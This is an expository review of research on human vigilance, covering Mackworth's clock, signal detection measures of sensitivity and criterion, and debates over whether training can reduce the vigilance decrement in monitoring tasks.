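# Training, Domain Expertise and Sustained Vigilance in Monitoring Tasks

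## What a vigilance task is and how its results are scored

Vigilance is the ability to keep watch for rare but important events over a long time. Radar operators, baggage screeners and drivers of partly automated cars depend on it. Psychologists study it with vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for rare, unpredictable signals throughout a long session. Their best-known finding is that people catch fewer signals as the session goes on. This fall in detection, or the slowing of responses that often comes with it, is called the vigilance decrement. It is hard to establish whether training can reduce the decrement, because detections can fall for several reasons and a training programme may affect only one of them.

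### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar crews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips of German submarines. The crews were extensively trained and had every reason to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they were on watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press). In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory.

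His apparatus was a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step every second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes; Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* has about 12 per half-hour. So somewhere between one movement in 100 and one in 150 was a signal. Anyone can do this for a minute. Mackworth had people do it for an hour, for two hours, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. (In further versions the observers had a second job, such as waiting for a telephone message.)

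Performance dropped sharply after the first half-hour and stayed low, but observers who had a break after half an hour recovered fully. National Academies Press reports an early loss of about 10 percent and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Curves from other laboratories show the same pattern at different detection rates. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three of them. One group's detection rate fell from about 85 percent to about 75, and the other two groups began around 70 percent and ended a little above 50.

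Teichner (1972) plotted the results of 37 studies together in *Predicting Human Performance III* and concluded that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss in performance is small, develops quickly and is practically complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals gave larger losses, and he attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. Mackworth's clock has a moving signal, so on Teichner's reading some of its decline has little to do with attention. He also thought that the studies he pooled were poor, and that researchers had presumed the curve of decline more than they had established it. Later work has supported the curve as an average, but the evidence for it in individuals is much weaker. Hemmerich and colleagues cite modelling work in which single observers rarely followed the smooth exponential drop that fits the group.

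### What makes the decline larger or smaller

The size of the decrement depends heavily on the task. In demanding versions, it can appear within the first few minutes. One of the strongest influences is the event rate, the number of items an observer must judge per minute, whether or not they are signals. Mackworth's clock had an event rate of 60. A faster rate makes detection slower and less accurate and tends to steepen the decline.

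Several experimenters found that a faster display hurt performance even when they added signals in proportion, according to National Academies Press. The effect therefore isn't only due to signals becoming a smaller share of what the observer sees. Performance also got worse when Mark Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals between events irregular, which kept observers from resting between events as they can when the intervals are fixed.

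Prevalence is the share of items that are signals, and people detect a larger proportion of them when it is high. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun (1969) showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. They varied the prevalence between 2 and 36 percent. Correct and false reports both rose with prevalence, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a greater readiness to report a signal.

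People detect brighter, louder or longer signals more often and more consistently, though the gain from longer duration levels off at about four seconds. When Derek Corcoran and colleagues turned up the volume of the sounds halfway through a watch, detections rose and stayed higher, reversing the usual decline. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, lists brief, faint, improbable and simple signals as the ones with the greatest decrement.

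Memory load also influences performance. In a simultaneous task, each item contains everything the observer needs to judge it, as when one of two lights shown together is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer has to compare each item with a remembered standard. For example, if both lights dim together, only someone who remembers their usual brightness can notice.

### Sensitivity and criterion

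The percentage of signals detected is an ambiguous score. An observer may miss a signal because it has become harder to distinguish from everything else, or because the observer has become more reluctant to report it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, separates these two causes by counting false reports as well as correct ones.

The theory treats every item as producing some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Signals produce more on average, but both kinds of item vary, so their two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. A yes to a signal is a hit and a yes to a non-signal is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d' and read "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the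 midpoint between the peaks: zero is neutral, and a positive value means that the observer wants more evidence. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Suppose an observer begins a watch with 80 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms. Then d' is 0.842 + 1.645, or 2.49, and c is 0.40. An hour later, hits have fallen to 65 percent. The false-alarm rate at that point is needed to tell whether the observer's sensitivity (d') has fallen, the response criterion (c) has become stricter, or both.

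| Point in the watch | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| End, false alarms unchanged | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| End, false alarms lower | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| End, observer attends to 13 items in 16 | 65% | 4.1% | 2.13 | 0.68 |

If false alarms stay at 5 percent, d' falls from 2.49 to 2.03, and the observer has become worse at telling signals from non-signals. The criterion, c, also changes, but only because the midpoint it is measured from has shifted; the cutoff stays in the same place relative to the non-signals. If false alarms drop to 2 percent, d' barely changes, from 2.49 to 2.44, while c doubles from 0.40 to 0.83. This observer tells signals from non-signals about as well as before but says yes less often. Both observers would get the same score in a study that recorded only hits.

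The last row shows the effect of lapses, periods when the observer stops attending. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised this complication in 1963. Someone whose eyes or mind are elsewhere for three of every sixteen items, but who is otherwise unchanged, loses the same proportion of hits and false alarms. The scores then show a moderate loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, though neither changed while the person was watching.

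A stricter criterion is not necessarily a fault. Gawron gives the formula for the ideal cutoff as a likelihood ratio, β. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence must be when a signal is present than when it is absent for a yes to be worthwhile.

$$\beta_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{P(\text{non-signal})}{P(\text{signal})} \times \frac{\text{value of a correct rejection} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a hit} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

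If one item in a hundred is a signal and all outcomes matter equally, the ideal ratio is 99. The observer whose false alarms fell went from about 2.7 to about 7.6, so by this standard the later, stricter behaviour was better. If hits and misses matter fifty times as much as false alarms and correct rejections, as they might in a search for submarines, the ideal ratio is about 2, and the observer was closer to it at the start. Angus Craig used this kind of adjustment to explain the decrement. He argued that people begin a watch by overestimating how often signals will come, then cut back their reports until these roughly match the true rate. His 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea that this accounts for a large part of the criterion shift.

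### When sensitivity itself falls

The first two teams to publish experiments applying signal detection theory to long watches did so in the same year, 1963, and disagreed. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion. Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor, whose observers looked for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand, found that d' declined. By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, could review dozens of experiments. The consistent effect of passing time, he concluded, was a stricter criterion; a loss of sensitivity was the less usual result, and where it was statistically reliable it came to about 20 percent. (The fall from 2.49 to 2.03 in the table is 18 percent.)

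Raja Parasuraman's 1979 paper offered a rule for when to expect that loss. In his main experiment, as Klein and Feltmate describe it, four groups of listeners practised and then worked through three 15-minute blocks. Two groups did a simultaneous task, in which every event was a burst of noise and the signal was a 1,000-hertz tone inside it. For the other two, every event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, which listeners could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. Events came 15 or 30 times a minute, with about one signal a minute at the slow rate and two at the fast rate, so signal prevalence was the same at both rates. Listeners rated their confidence after every event, which gave Parasuraman several points per condition for estimating d'.

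Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests that each adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had both the successive task and the fast rate. A second experiment, which used lights, found the same effect of memory load, with hits declining in all three conditions but d' declining only in the successive one. When Parasuraman sorted the earlier literature by the same features, the reliable losses of sensitivity were in successive tasks with a fast rate, though not every such task showed one. He attributed these losses to the memory requirement. Klein and Feltmate are unsure, because a run of near-identical tones may also make the next tone harder to hear in a way that noise bursts would not.

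The rule turned out to be too narrow. Judi See and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 conditions, and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. The average loss was 0.73, measured as the change between the first and last periods of the watch divided by the variability of the scores. The effect of event rate depended on the type of judgement and the material. For successive judgements of physical features such as brightness, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous judgements of symbols such as digits, it rose to about 0.5. For successive judgements of symbols and simultaneous judgements of physical features, a faster rate slightly reduced the loss.

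### Why few false alarms make d' unreliable

Those 138 effect sizes depend on d', which has a known weakness. It changes most steeply with the false-alarm rate when that rate is near zero, and people in classic vigilance tasks make very few false alarms. At exactly zero the formula gives infinity, so researchers apply a correction, commonly by adding half a response to each count. If two observers each have 80 percent hits and no false alarms, but one saw 100 non-signals and the other 500, the first has a corrected d' of about 3.4 and the second about 3.9. Their hit and false-alarm rates are the same, yet the gap in d' is bigger than the whole loss of sensitivity in the worked case above.

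The more serious problem is that a change of criterion can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an observer with a true d' of 3.93 starts with 80 percent hits and one false alarm per thousand non-signals, then grows stricter until hits fall to 65 percent. False alarms must then fall to about one in five thousand. In a block of 500 non-signals, the expected number of false alarms falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the experimenter will usually count zero both times. Because hits have fallen and false alarms seem unchanged, the computed d' drops by almost half a unit, although the observer's sensitivity has not changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, regard this floor effect as a major limitation of current vigilance research.

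David Thomson and colleagues (2016) showed that a shift in criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Their participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words were all everyday objects, which people almost never mistake for animals. For the second group, the other words included a few lures, which were animals without four legs, and there were as many lures as targets. When the researchers calculated scores from all the responses, both groups lost sensitivity and adopted a stricter criterion. When they used only the targets and lures, where people did make mistakes, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the shift in criterion remained. They concluded that most of the supposed sensitivity loss in modern tasks could be such an artefact.

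One experiment can't support that broad a conclusion, and Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal the following year. Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics on the main point. They accept that the floor effect is real, but argue that Thomson's team overlooked large parts of the vigilance literature and wasn't justified in rejecting sensitivity loss entirely.

A newer method partly avoids the problem by varying the strength of the signal and fitting a curve to the detections at each strength. A loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses each distort the curve differently. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found evidence for all three. Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to a large existing data set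 and found evidence for lapses instead of the decline in sensitivity that the original analysis had shown. The evidence for a stricter criterion is therefore solid, the evidence for lapses is growing, and sensitivity probably does decline in some demanding tasks, though less often than the 1995 figures suggest. In training studies, a reported gain in d' deserves little weight by itself if the task produced almost no false alarms.

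### Level and slope

The way a study summarises a watch can also hide a training effect. Suppose that untrained observers detect 80, 70, 66 and 65 percent of signals in four successive half-hours, and that trained observers detect 90, 80, 76 and 75 percent. Training has raised the level, meaning how well people detect signals overall, by ten points in every half-hour. Both groups lose 15 points between the first half-hour and the last, so the slope, meaning how fast detection falls during the watch, is the same. A study that reported only the slope would miss the benefit of training.

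If a study reported only the average for each group, 70 percent against 80, readers could not tell this outcome from one in which training had stopped the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues complain that many papers give one average for the whole task without analysing change over time. Teichner pointed out that most of the loss happens in the first 30 minutes, so averaging scores over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes also tends to hide the steepest part of the decline. He also objected that few studies properly measured how well their observers could detect the signal before the watch began, which leaves little basis for measuring a decline.

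Performance can also be mediocre from the beginning and stay that way, so a flat slope does not necessarily mean that observers did well. In the early 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues gave people complicated displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear. Over several hours, performance declined little or not at all, but the observers missed a good many signals throughout.

Even the comparison of slopes depends on the scale. If false alarms stay at 5 percent, the untrained group's fall from 80 to 65 percent is a drop of 0.46 in d', while the trained group's fall from 90 to 75 percent is a drop of 0.61. The two declines are equal in percentage points, but in d' the trained group's is steeper. By contrast, a group that detects practically every signal can look as if it has not declined because the task is too easy to register a small loss, so its flat line is little evidence about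 its attention. The distinction between level and slope matters most for resource theory, which holds that sustained attention draws on a limited supply that a demanding watch uses up faster than it is restored. The theory concerns the slope and is quite compatible with training that raises the level.

### Three common tasks

In the classic vigil, modelled on Mackworth's clock, the observer mostly does nothing and responds to a rare event. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), the participant instead responds to most events, pressing a key for every digit in a sequence except one, such as 3. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a timer starts at unpredictable moments and the participant stops it as fast as possible. The test usually lasts ten minutes or less, and the scores are reaction times and the number of very slow responses, conventionally those of half a second or more.

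Results on one of these tasks may not hold for another. The psychomotor vigilance task requires no discrimination, since every event calls for the same response. Its designers wanted a test that was sensitive to sleep loss but barely affected by practice, and they succeeded. Hemmerich and colleagues therefore separate arousal vigilance, which is staying ready to react quickly, from executive vigilance, which is deciding whether each event is the critical one. Caffeine and physical exercise affect the two differently. A training programme that shortened reaction times on the psychomotor task might not help a radiologist read scans.

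The SART requires an easy decision, made under pressure from a habit of pressing, so its errors reflect a failure to stop the hand at least as much as a failure to notice the digit. A participant who learns to wait a moment longer before each press will make fewer errors without any improvement in attention. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) concluded that the SART's digits are too easy to tell apart to make it a good vigilance task. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that when researchers modify the SART and a similar task so that responses become rare, as they are in a classic vigil, the decrement is no longer robust. These problems matter for training research because a short computer task costs far less to run as an outcome measure than a two-hour watch.

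Even within the classic vigil, people who do well with sounds often do not do well with lights. Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement arises largely because experiments make people stare at something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that drivers of automated cars, and people on surveillance and military monitoring tasks, show similar declines under realistic conditions. Hancock's argument still bears on how far a gain measured in a laboratory would carry over to a job.

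### Four candidate remedies

The simplest remedy is instruction, which means telling people to stay alert or explaining what is at stake. It takes almost no time or money, and it could plausibly change the criterion or reduce lapses without making signals easier to see. Practice with feedback gives observers knowledge of results, meaning information about their hits, misses and false alarms. It might correct a badly placed criterion and also teach people what a signal looks like. Mindfulness training is practice in holding attention on a chosen object, such as the breath, and returning it when it wanders, so it is aimed most directly at lapses.

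Domain expertise, the knowledge and practised perception specific to one field, can make signals easier to detect. A shadow on a mammogram that a novice can barely make out may be plain to an experienced reader. Since performance generally declines less over time when signals are more visible, expertise might reduce the decline as well as raise the level of performance. It is the only one of the four that would not be expected to help on Mackworth's clock.

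## The case that training cannot remove the limit

The most pessimistic view of these remedies is that the brain is biologically unable to sustain close attention for long, and that people lapse however skilled or willing they are. On this view, employers should redesign monitoring jobs and stop expecting training to prevent these lapses. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) put it most strongly in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, calling perfect vigilance "fundamentally impossible". Much of the evidence comes from resource theory, an older research programme whose conclusions about training are milder.

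### Resource theory

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman, Gerald Matthews and their colleagues argued that watching a quiet display is hard work. Psychologists had long regarded it as tedious but easy, and blamed the decrement on understimulation and falling arousal. In their account, Warm and his colleagues hold that people have a limited capacity for processing information, which they divide among their tasks. Judging each item on a display uses some of that capacity, and a long watch leaves no time to recover it. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes the decrement as the depletion of "reservoirs of energy that cannot be replenished in the time available". *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) presents this as the leading account of sustained attention, while Hemmerich and colleagues count it among several that partly contradict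 one another.

Helton and Russell (2015) identify the resource that runs down with specific executive processes closely tied to working memory, not with willpower, and expect a larger decline in tasks with a heavier memory load. This fits well with Parasuraman's 1979 result, in which sensitivity fell only in the fast task that relied on memory. *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings* (Fraulini et al., 2017) defends the theory against critics in a form where depletion explains only the decline in sensitivity. A stricter criterion and plain lapses, which account for much of the fall in detections, need a further explanation.

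*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) supports its claim with comparisons between types of task, workload ratings, brain measurements and signs of stress. The brain measurements are useful because they don't depend on observers' own reports. In a 1998 experiment by Mayleben and colleagues, observers watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes while an ultrasound probe on each side of the head tracked the speed of blood in a main artery of the brain. Active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens the vessels and brings in more blood. One group looked for pairs in which one line was slightly taller than the other. The other group looked for pairs in which both lines were 3 millimetres taller than usual, which they could recognise only by remembering the usual height. Pilot work had matched the two tasks for difficulty when people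 were alert.

Detections and blood speed in the brain fell together in both groups. Blood moved faster in the memory task, mostly on the right side. A control group looked at the same display for 30 minutes with nothing to detect, and their blood speed stayed steady, so the decline came from doing the task rather than from looking at the display.

This is good evidence that brain activity changes during a watch, but not that a supply ran out. The brain of an observer who gradually stopped trying would also need less blood. The difference matters for training because people might learn to keep trying but could hardly learn to use a supply that had run out.

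Warm and his co-workers also report that reliable warnings of an imminent signal eliminate the decrement. Hitchcock and colleagues showed this in 1999 with a simulated air traffic control display, where the signals were planes on a collision course. Resource theory can easily explain the result, since a forewarned observer can rest between warnings. The result also means that the decrement depends on the demands of the task and not on time alone.

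### Ratings of workload and stress

*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known test of whether observers are trying. Ian Robertson and colleagues had proposed that repetitive watching makes people mindless, so that they withdraw effort without meaning to. If so, a task that encourages routine responding should feel less demanding and less stressful than an ordinary vigilance task.

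Sixty-four undergraduates played quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Twenty times a minute, a large green dot flashed for a fifth of a second with a smaller dot on either side. The part was good if the small dots were equally far from the centre and damaged if one was farther out, which happened one time in twenty. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed for good parts and held back for damaged ones, as in the SART, which Robertson's group had devised. Everyone first practised for eight minutes while a recorded voice announced hits and misses, and the experimenters kept only those who caught at least 75 percent of signals.

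Half of each group then rated the workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The other half filled in a questionnaire before and after the watch about their worry, distress and engagement with the task. To check that both instruments could detect an easy task, the experimenters gave them to another 64 students who had spent four minutes sorting cards by suit.

Detections fell in both vigils, more steeply in the ordinary one. False alarms averaged 3.0 percent in the ordinary vigil and 15.8 percent in the one with frequent pressing. The two groups rated their workload almost identically, near the top of the scale and far above the ratings for card sorting. Both were more distressed and less engaged than the card sorters and a large British sample used as the norm. Their intrusive thoughts about how well they were doing rose from 0.20 standard deviations below that norm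 to 0.56 above it. Grier and colleagues concluded that effortful attention describes vigilance better than mindlessness does.

The ratings leave little doubt that 50 minutes of watching is unpleasant and feels like work, but they are weaker evidence of why detections fell. The students rated their workload only once, at the end, and a high rating could reflect the effort of repeatedly bringing a wandering mind back to the screen. The engagement scale covers energy, motivation and concentration, so engagement would also drop if attention had drifted. With 16 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which makes "almost identical" a weak finding. In the version with frequent pressing, an observer who daydreamed and pressed nothing also got credit for detecting every damaged part that went by, so that version's gentler decline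 is hard to interpret.

The study offers even less evidence against training, and the paper does not use it that way. The paper argues that if mindlessness had caused the decline, managers would have had few options besides full automation or harsh punishment. Because observers were working hard, lighter demands should help, and the paper suggests clearer signals, sounds instead of visual signals, reliable warnings, and feedback on performance. Practice that makes each judgement easier should help for the same reason, because it would use up the observer's capacity more slowly. Resource theory implies that some decline will return whenever a task uses capacity faster than the observer restores it, but it sets no minimum on how much capacity a task must use.

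### Sharpe and Tyndall's argument

Sharpe and Tyndall go further, arguing that perfect vigilance, "a hypothetical state of absolute, uninterrupted environmental awareness", is impossible. They don't rely on resource theory, which they think cannot explain why the decrement sets in so quickly or why people recover so fast after a short break. They also criticize its main rivals, and base their own case on several different kinds of limits.

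Sharpe and Tyndall start from the premise that attention is never continuous, because perceptual sensitivity rises and falls several times a second, in step with brain waves of roughly 4 to 12 cycles per second. This may well be true, but these fluctuations are present from the first minute of a watch to the last. They could make an observer miss some very brief signals, but they can't by themselves explain why the observer does worse after half an hour. Sharpe and Tyndall are also inconsistent about the figures. Their later article for psychologists, *Designing for human attention*, cites the same review for fluctuations every 7 to 12 seconds, dozens of times slower, and suggests arranging demanding work around them.

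A second group of findings concerns recovery. During focused attention, the brainstem system that regulates alertness by releasing norepinephrine works in a mode that the researchers call unsustainable. Some inhibitory nerve cells adapt with use and need rest. The default mode network, a set of regions active during rest and mind-wandering, supports memory and creative thought, so the researchers regard its interruptions of focused attention as useful. People also begin to neglect a goal unless they occasionally refresh it in memory.

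These findings matter more than the pulses do, because a need for recovery could produce a decline over time. However, Sharpe and Tyndall give no figure linking the recovery of cells or networks to the number of signals an observer misses. The durations they cite vary widely. Trained lifeguards deteriorate within 10 minutes of continuous watching, but operators directly controlling an industrial process can work for up to 45 minutes before the loss becomes significant. This may be because direct control keeps a person busier than watching does, but if so, the limit depends heavily on the job.

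Finally, Sharpe and Tyndall argue that nobody escapes the limit. Elite soldiers and expert meditators can sustain attention for unusually long periods, and drugs such as modafinil and training with live feedback on brain activity can improve it. But these people's attention still fluctuates and lapses when researchers look closely, and Sharpe and Tyndall describe the gains as "optimized attention management" that leaves the underlying limit in place. One of the two papers they cite for the lapses reports in its title that mindfulness training reduced mind-wandering. Their description also makes the thesis very hard to test, because if every improvement is better management of the limit and every lapse is proof of it, no result from a training study could count against them.

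They conclude from this that attempts to sustain attention "through willpower and training alone" have been misguided, and that designers should fit systems to people. They recommend shorter spells of watching mixed with other work, devices that detect lapses from eye movements, and automation for routine detection. For example, a drowning detector could watch the pool while a lifeguard judges whether a motionless swimmer is holding their breath on purpose. Much of this advice is sensible whether or not training can remove the limit. They also grant that selection and training can improve attention "within certain bounds", which would satisfy most people who run training programmes.

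### The study of elite soldiers

Sharpe and Tyndall cite Matthews and colleagues (2019) as showing two things about soldiers. In the 2025 commentary, it is that intensive training lets US Army Rangers and other elite soldiers stay vigilant beyond typical limits. In *Designing for human attention*, it is that even intensive training cannot keep vigilance high indefinitely. These claims are compatible, since a soldier might stay vigilant longer than most people but not indefinitely. But the study could support either claim only if it trained some soldiers.

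*Predicting Battlefield Vigilance* (2014) seems not to have tested a training programme or elite troops, since its abstract mentions neither. It appeared in the journal *Ergonomics* five years before the date cited, and it looked for tests that predict who will be good at monitoring. The researchers gave 462 people a battery of ability tests, a short and demanding vigilance task, and questionnaires about stress, then had them monitor a simulated battlefield for an hour. The battery predicted between 24 and 44 percent of the differences in performance, depending on the version of the task, while standard tests typically predict less than 10 percent.

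Weldon and Shingledecker (2009), in *Vigilant Warrior™*, evidently describe the same experiment, with the same number of participants, the same four hour-long tasks and the same Army contract. Participants watched columns of military vehicles on a map and monitored the two gun barrels of a lead tank. In one task they reported barrels of unequal length, and in the other three they reported barrels that were both longer than usual. The barrels appeared once a second for a twentieth of a second. Each participant had two two-minute practice sessions before the hour began. Weldon and Shingledecker don't say who the 462 participants were, though the 210 people in their preliminary study came from psychology classes at the University of Cincinnati.

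The predicted outcome was each person's average d' over the whole hour, so the analysis covered average performance but not how performance changed during the hour. The study shows that people differ a good deal in how well they monitor, and that a 12-minute sample of their performance helps identify the better ones. It provides no evidence for or against an effect of training, so the claim about elite performers rests largely on studies of meditators and lifeguards.

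### What impossibility implies about training

Even if every premise were true, "nobody can be perfectly vigilant" would not imply "training cannot improve vigilance". Practice makes typists more accurate, even though no typist is free of errors. The table repeats the figures for the untrained group, whose detections fall from 80 to 65 percent during a watch, and adds three invented results for a trained group.

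| Group | Start of watch | End of watch | Could training raise the level? | Could training slow the decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% | 65% | | |
| Trained, result A | 90% | 75% | Yes | No |
| Trained, result B | 80% | 75% | Little at the start | Yes |
| Trained, result C | 90% | 88% | Yes | Yes |

All three results are consistent with Sharpe and Tyndall's thesis, because the trained observers still miss signals. Result A, the earlier example in which the level is higher but the slope is unchanged, is also what we would expect if training could not change the slope. A supervisor would still welcome it, since the trained group finishes the watch 10 points ahead. Results B and C would show that the slope can change, even though some decline remains. The pessimistic view matters in practice only if it rules out B and C, and nothing about pulses or lapses does so.

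The evidence on individual differences has a similar gap, because it comes from untrained people. People's tendency to lapse is fairly stable, and a study of 10,000 people found that sustained attention develops through childhood and young adulthood and begins to decline only in the mid-40s. But a trait can be stable under ordinary conditions and still respond to practice, as muscular strength does.

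### The more guarded version

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, make a more careful case. They suggest that human attention is "genuinely finite" but add that this "remains an open empirical question". They allow that motivation has a real but modest effect, that experienced operators sometimes compensate with strategy and knowledge of their system, and that the distinction between hard and soft limits may be too simple. The paper leaves out the elite soldiers and still cites the meditators, but notes that their results could be interpreted in other ways. Its main evidence is now the consistency of the decline across occupations, including a scoping review that found the decline within 5 to 15 minutes.

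They now criticize resource theory and its relatives for encouraging the belief that good management can restore or redirect attention well enough to prevent the decrement. They think theorists should ask whether there are "hard ceilings on how long useful vigilance can be maintained". By a ceiling they mean the level a person can sustain indefinitely, roughly where the curve settles after its early fall. An intervention might delay the fall or make it gentler without raising that final level. They suspect that caffeine and modafinil work this way, and they know of no study that has systematically compared effects on the fall with effects on the final level in realistic monitoring tasks.

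This is an improvement because it turns an argument about impossibility into something researchers can measure. It also weakens the case that training cannot help. If a drug can slow the decline, then biology does not fix its rate, and it is reasonable to ask whether practice can slow it too. The paper concludes only that better training will not solve the problem if the task demands more than any human attention system can reliably sustain. Whether real monitoring jobs demand that much is still disputed.

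Sharpe and colleagues call for experiments that vary event rates, feedback schedules and team composition to test whether the limits hold. They also want trials that compare rotation, adaptive automation and monitoring of the operator's state with attempts to enhance attention, in equivalent simulations. Such a trial could favour redesign even if training worked, because redesign might work better or cost less.

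### What would refute the view

No finite watch could refute the claim that perfect vigilance is impossible, because an observer who missed nothing today might miss something tomorrow. The claim that training cannot slow the decline in performance during a watch is much easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to training or to an equally long and equally plausible alternative, then test them on a long watch weeks later. They would adjust the difficulty so that both groups started at the same level, and vary the strength of the signals to distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion or in lapses. If the trained group declined less, the claim would be false for that task. If the advantage also appeared on a different task, familiarity with one display would be an unlikely explanation.

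Testing the version with a ceiling requires a longer watch. If the trained group declined more slowly but had reached the same detection rate as everyone else after two hours, training would have delayed the decline without raising the ceiling. If it instead settled at a higher rate and stayed there, training would have raised the ceiling.

Resource theory is harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that training reduced the resources each judgement requires. Measurements of blood flow might help. If a trained group kept detecting signals while its blood flow fell as steeply as an untrained group's, the result would be hard to reconcile with the theory. Another test is to change the demands of the task. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains that overload theories, such as resource theory, predict a steeper decline when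 demands increase, whereas underload theories attribute the decline to tasks that demand too little. Researchers have reported support for both, so varying demand alone has not settled the matter.

There is some evidence that the slope can change. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, report that periodic feedback reduced the decline by an amount that depended on the observer's cognitive ability. This would be evidence that training can change the slope only if the decline remained smaller after the feedback stopped.

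## The case that staying alert is a trainable skill

Training could slow the decline in detection during a long watch in several ways. Observers might practise on one kind of signal until they catch it almost without trying. They might learn to notice when their minds have drifted and bring them back. Or they might get better at telling signals from non-signals, so that each judgement takes less effort. Only skill at correcting drift would be a general ability to stay alert, as useful for driving on a motorway as for monitoring a radar screen, while the other gains would be tied to particular signals.

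### Detection that becomes automatic

Around 1980 Walter Schneider and Arthur Fisk, at the University of Illinois, trained people to spot target letters among others that flashed past on a screen. *Automatic/Control Processing Concepts and Their Implications for the Training of Skill* (Schneider, 1982) draws on some 10,000 hours of such training. Schneider distinguishes controlled processing, which is slow, effortful and limited by short-term memory, from automatic processing, which is fast and takes little effort but develops only with practice. For example, people learning to read work out each letter at first, but with practice they take in whole words and can think about what they mean.

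The practice has to be consistent, meaning that an item that is a signal on one trial is never a non-signal on another. Schneider and Fisk (1982), in *Degree of consistent training*, varied how often a letter was a distractor while keeping the number of times it was a target the same. People who always searched for the same letters improved by about 35 percent. When a letter was a distractor twice as often as it was a target, practice brought no reliable improvement.

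The two men then tested both kinds of search in a 50-minute watch. In the consistent search, which had become automatic, hits dropped by about 15 percent but sensitivity did not fall. In the inconsistent search, hits dropped by about 35 percent. This is the best evidence that practised detection resists the decline, but it compares two kinds of search, not the same search before and after practice, so part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. Since sensitivity held steady in the consistent search, hits there presumably fell because observers became more reluctant to respond, which automatic detection doesn't prevent.

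On Mackworth's clock a double jump is always a signal, so the task already meets the condition of consistency. Schneider's results suggest why observers still don't become automatic on the job. Improvement depended on the number of correct detections, and searching without finding anything either had no effect or made people slightly worse. He generally saw substantial gains within 200 detections. At 12 double jumps per half-hour, an observer who missed nothing would need more than eight hours to reach 200. A training session with ten signals a minute would reach 200 in 20 minutes, though it might also teach people to expect far more signals than they will get on a real watch.

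The skills people learn this way are narrow. Participants who had learned to recognise a moving pattern lost their advantage when Schneider rotated it, and even a slight change to a simultaneous second task typically meant they needed another hour or two of practice. The breadth of the training mattered, though. People who practised responding to some members of a category, such as animals, kept most of the gain when responding to the other members.

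Schneider also thought that the resources behind controlled processing "do not improve with practice", but he meant the limit on how much a person can handle at once, such as about five items in memory. This may not rule out general training of alertness, since people might still learn to waste less of a fixed amount. About a quarter of his participants had great difficulty doing so and kept putting effort into a search that no longer needed it.

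### Mindlessness

Automatic responding can also cause errors. *Oops!* (Robertson, Manly and colleagues, 1997) introduced the SART, in which people saw 225 digits over 4.3 minutes and pressed a key for every digit except 3. In the healthy group, response times for the four presses before a 3 averaged 377 milliseconds when people correctly held back and 328 when they pressed by mistake. People slowed down again after a mistake. Robertson and colleagues concluded that attention had drifted, so people pressed in rhythm without first deciding whether to respond to the digit.

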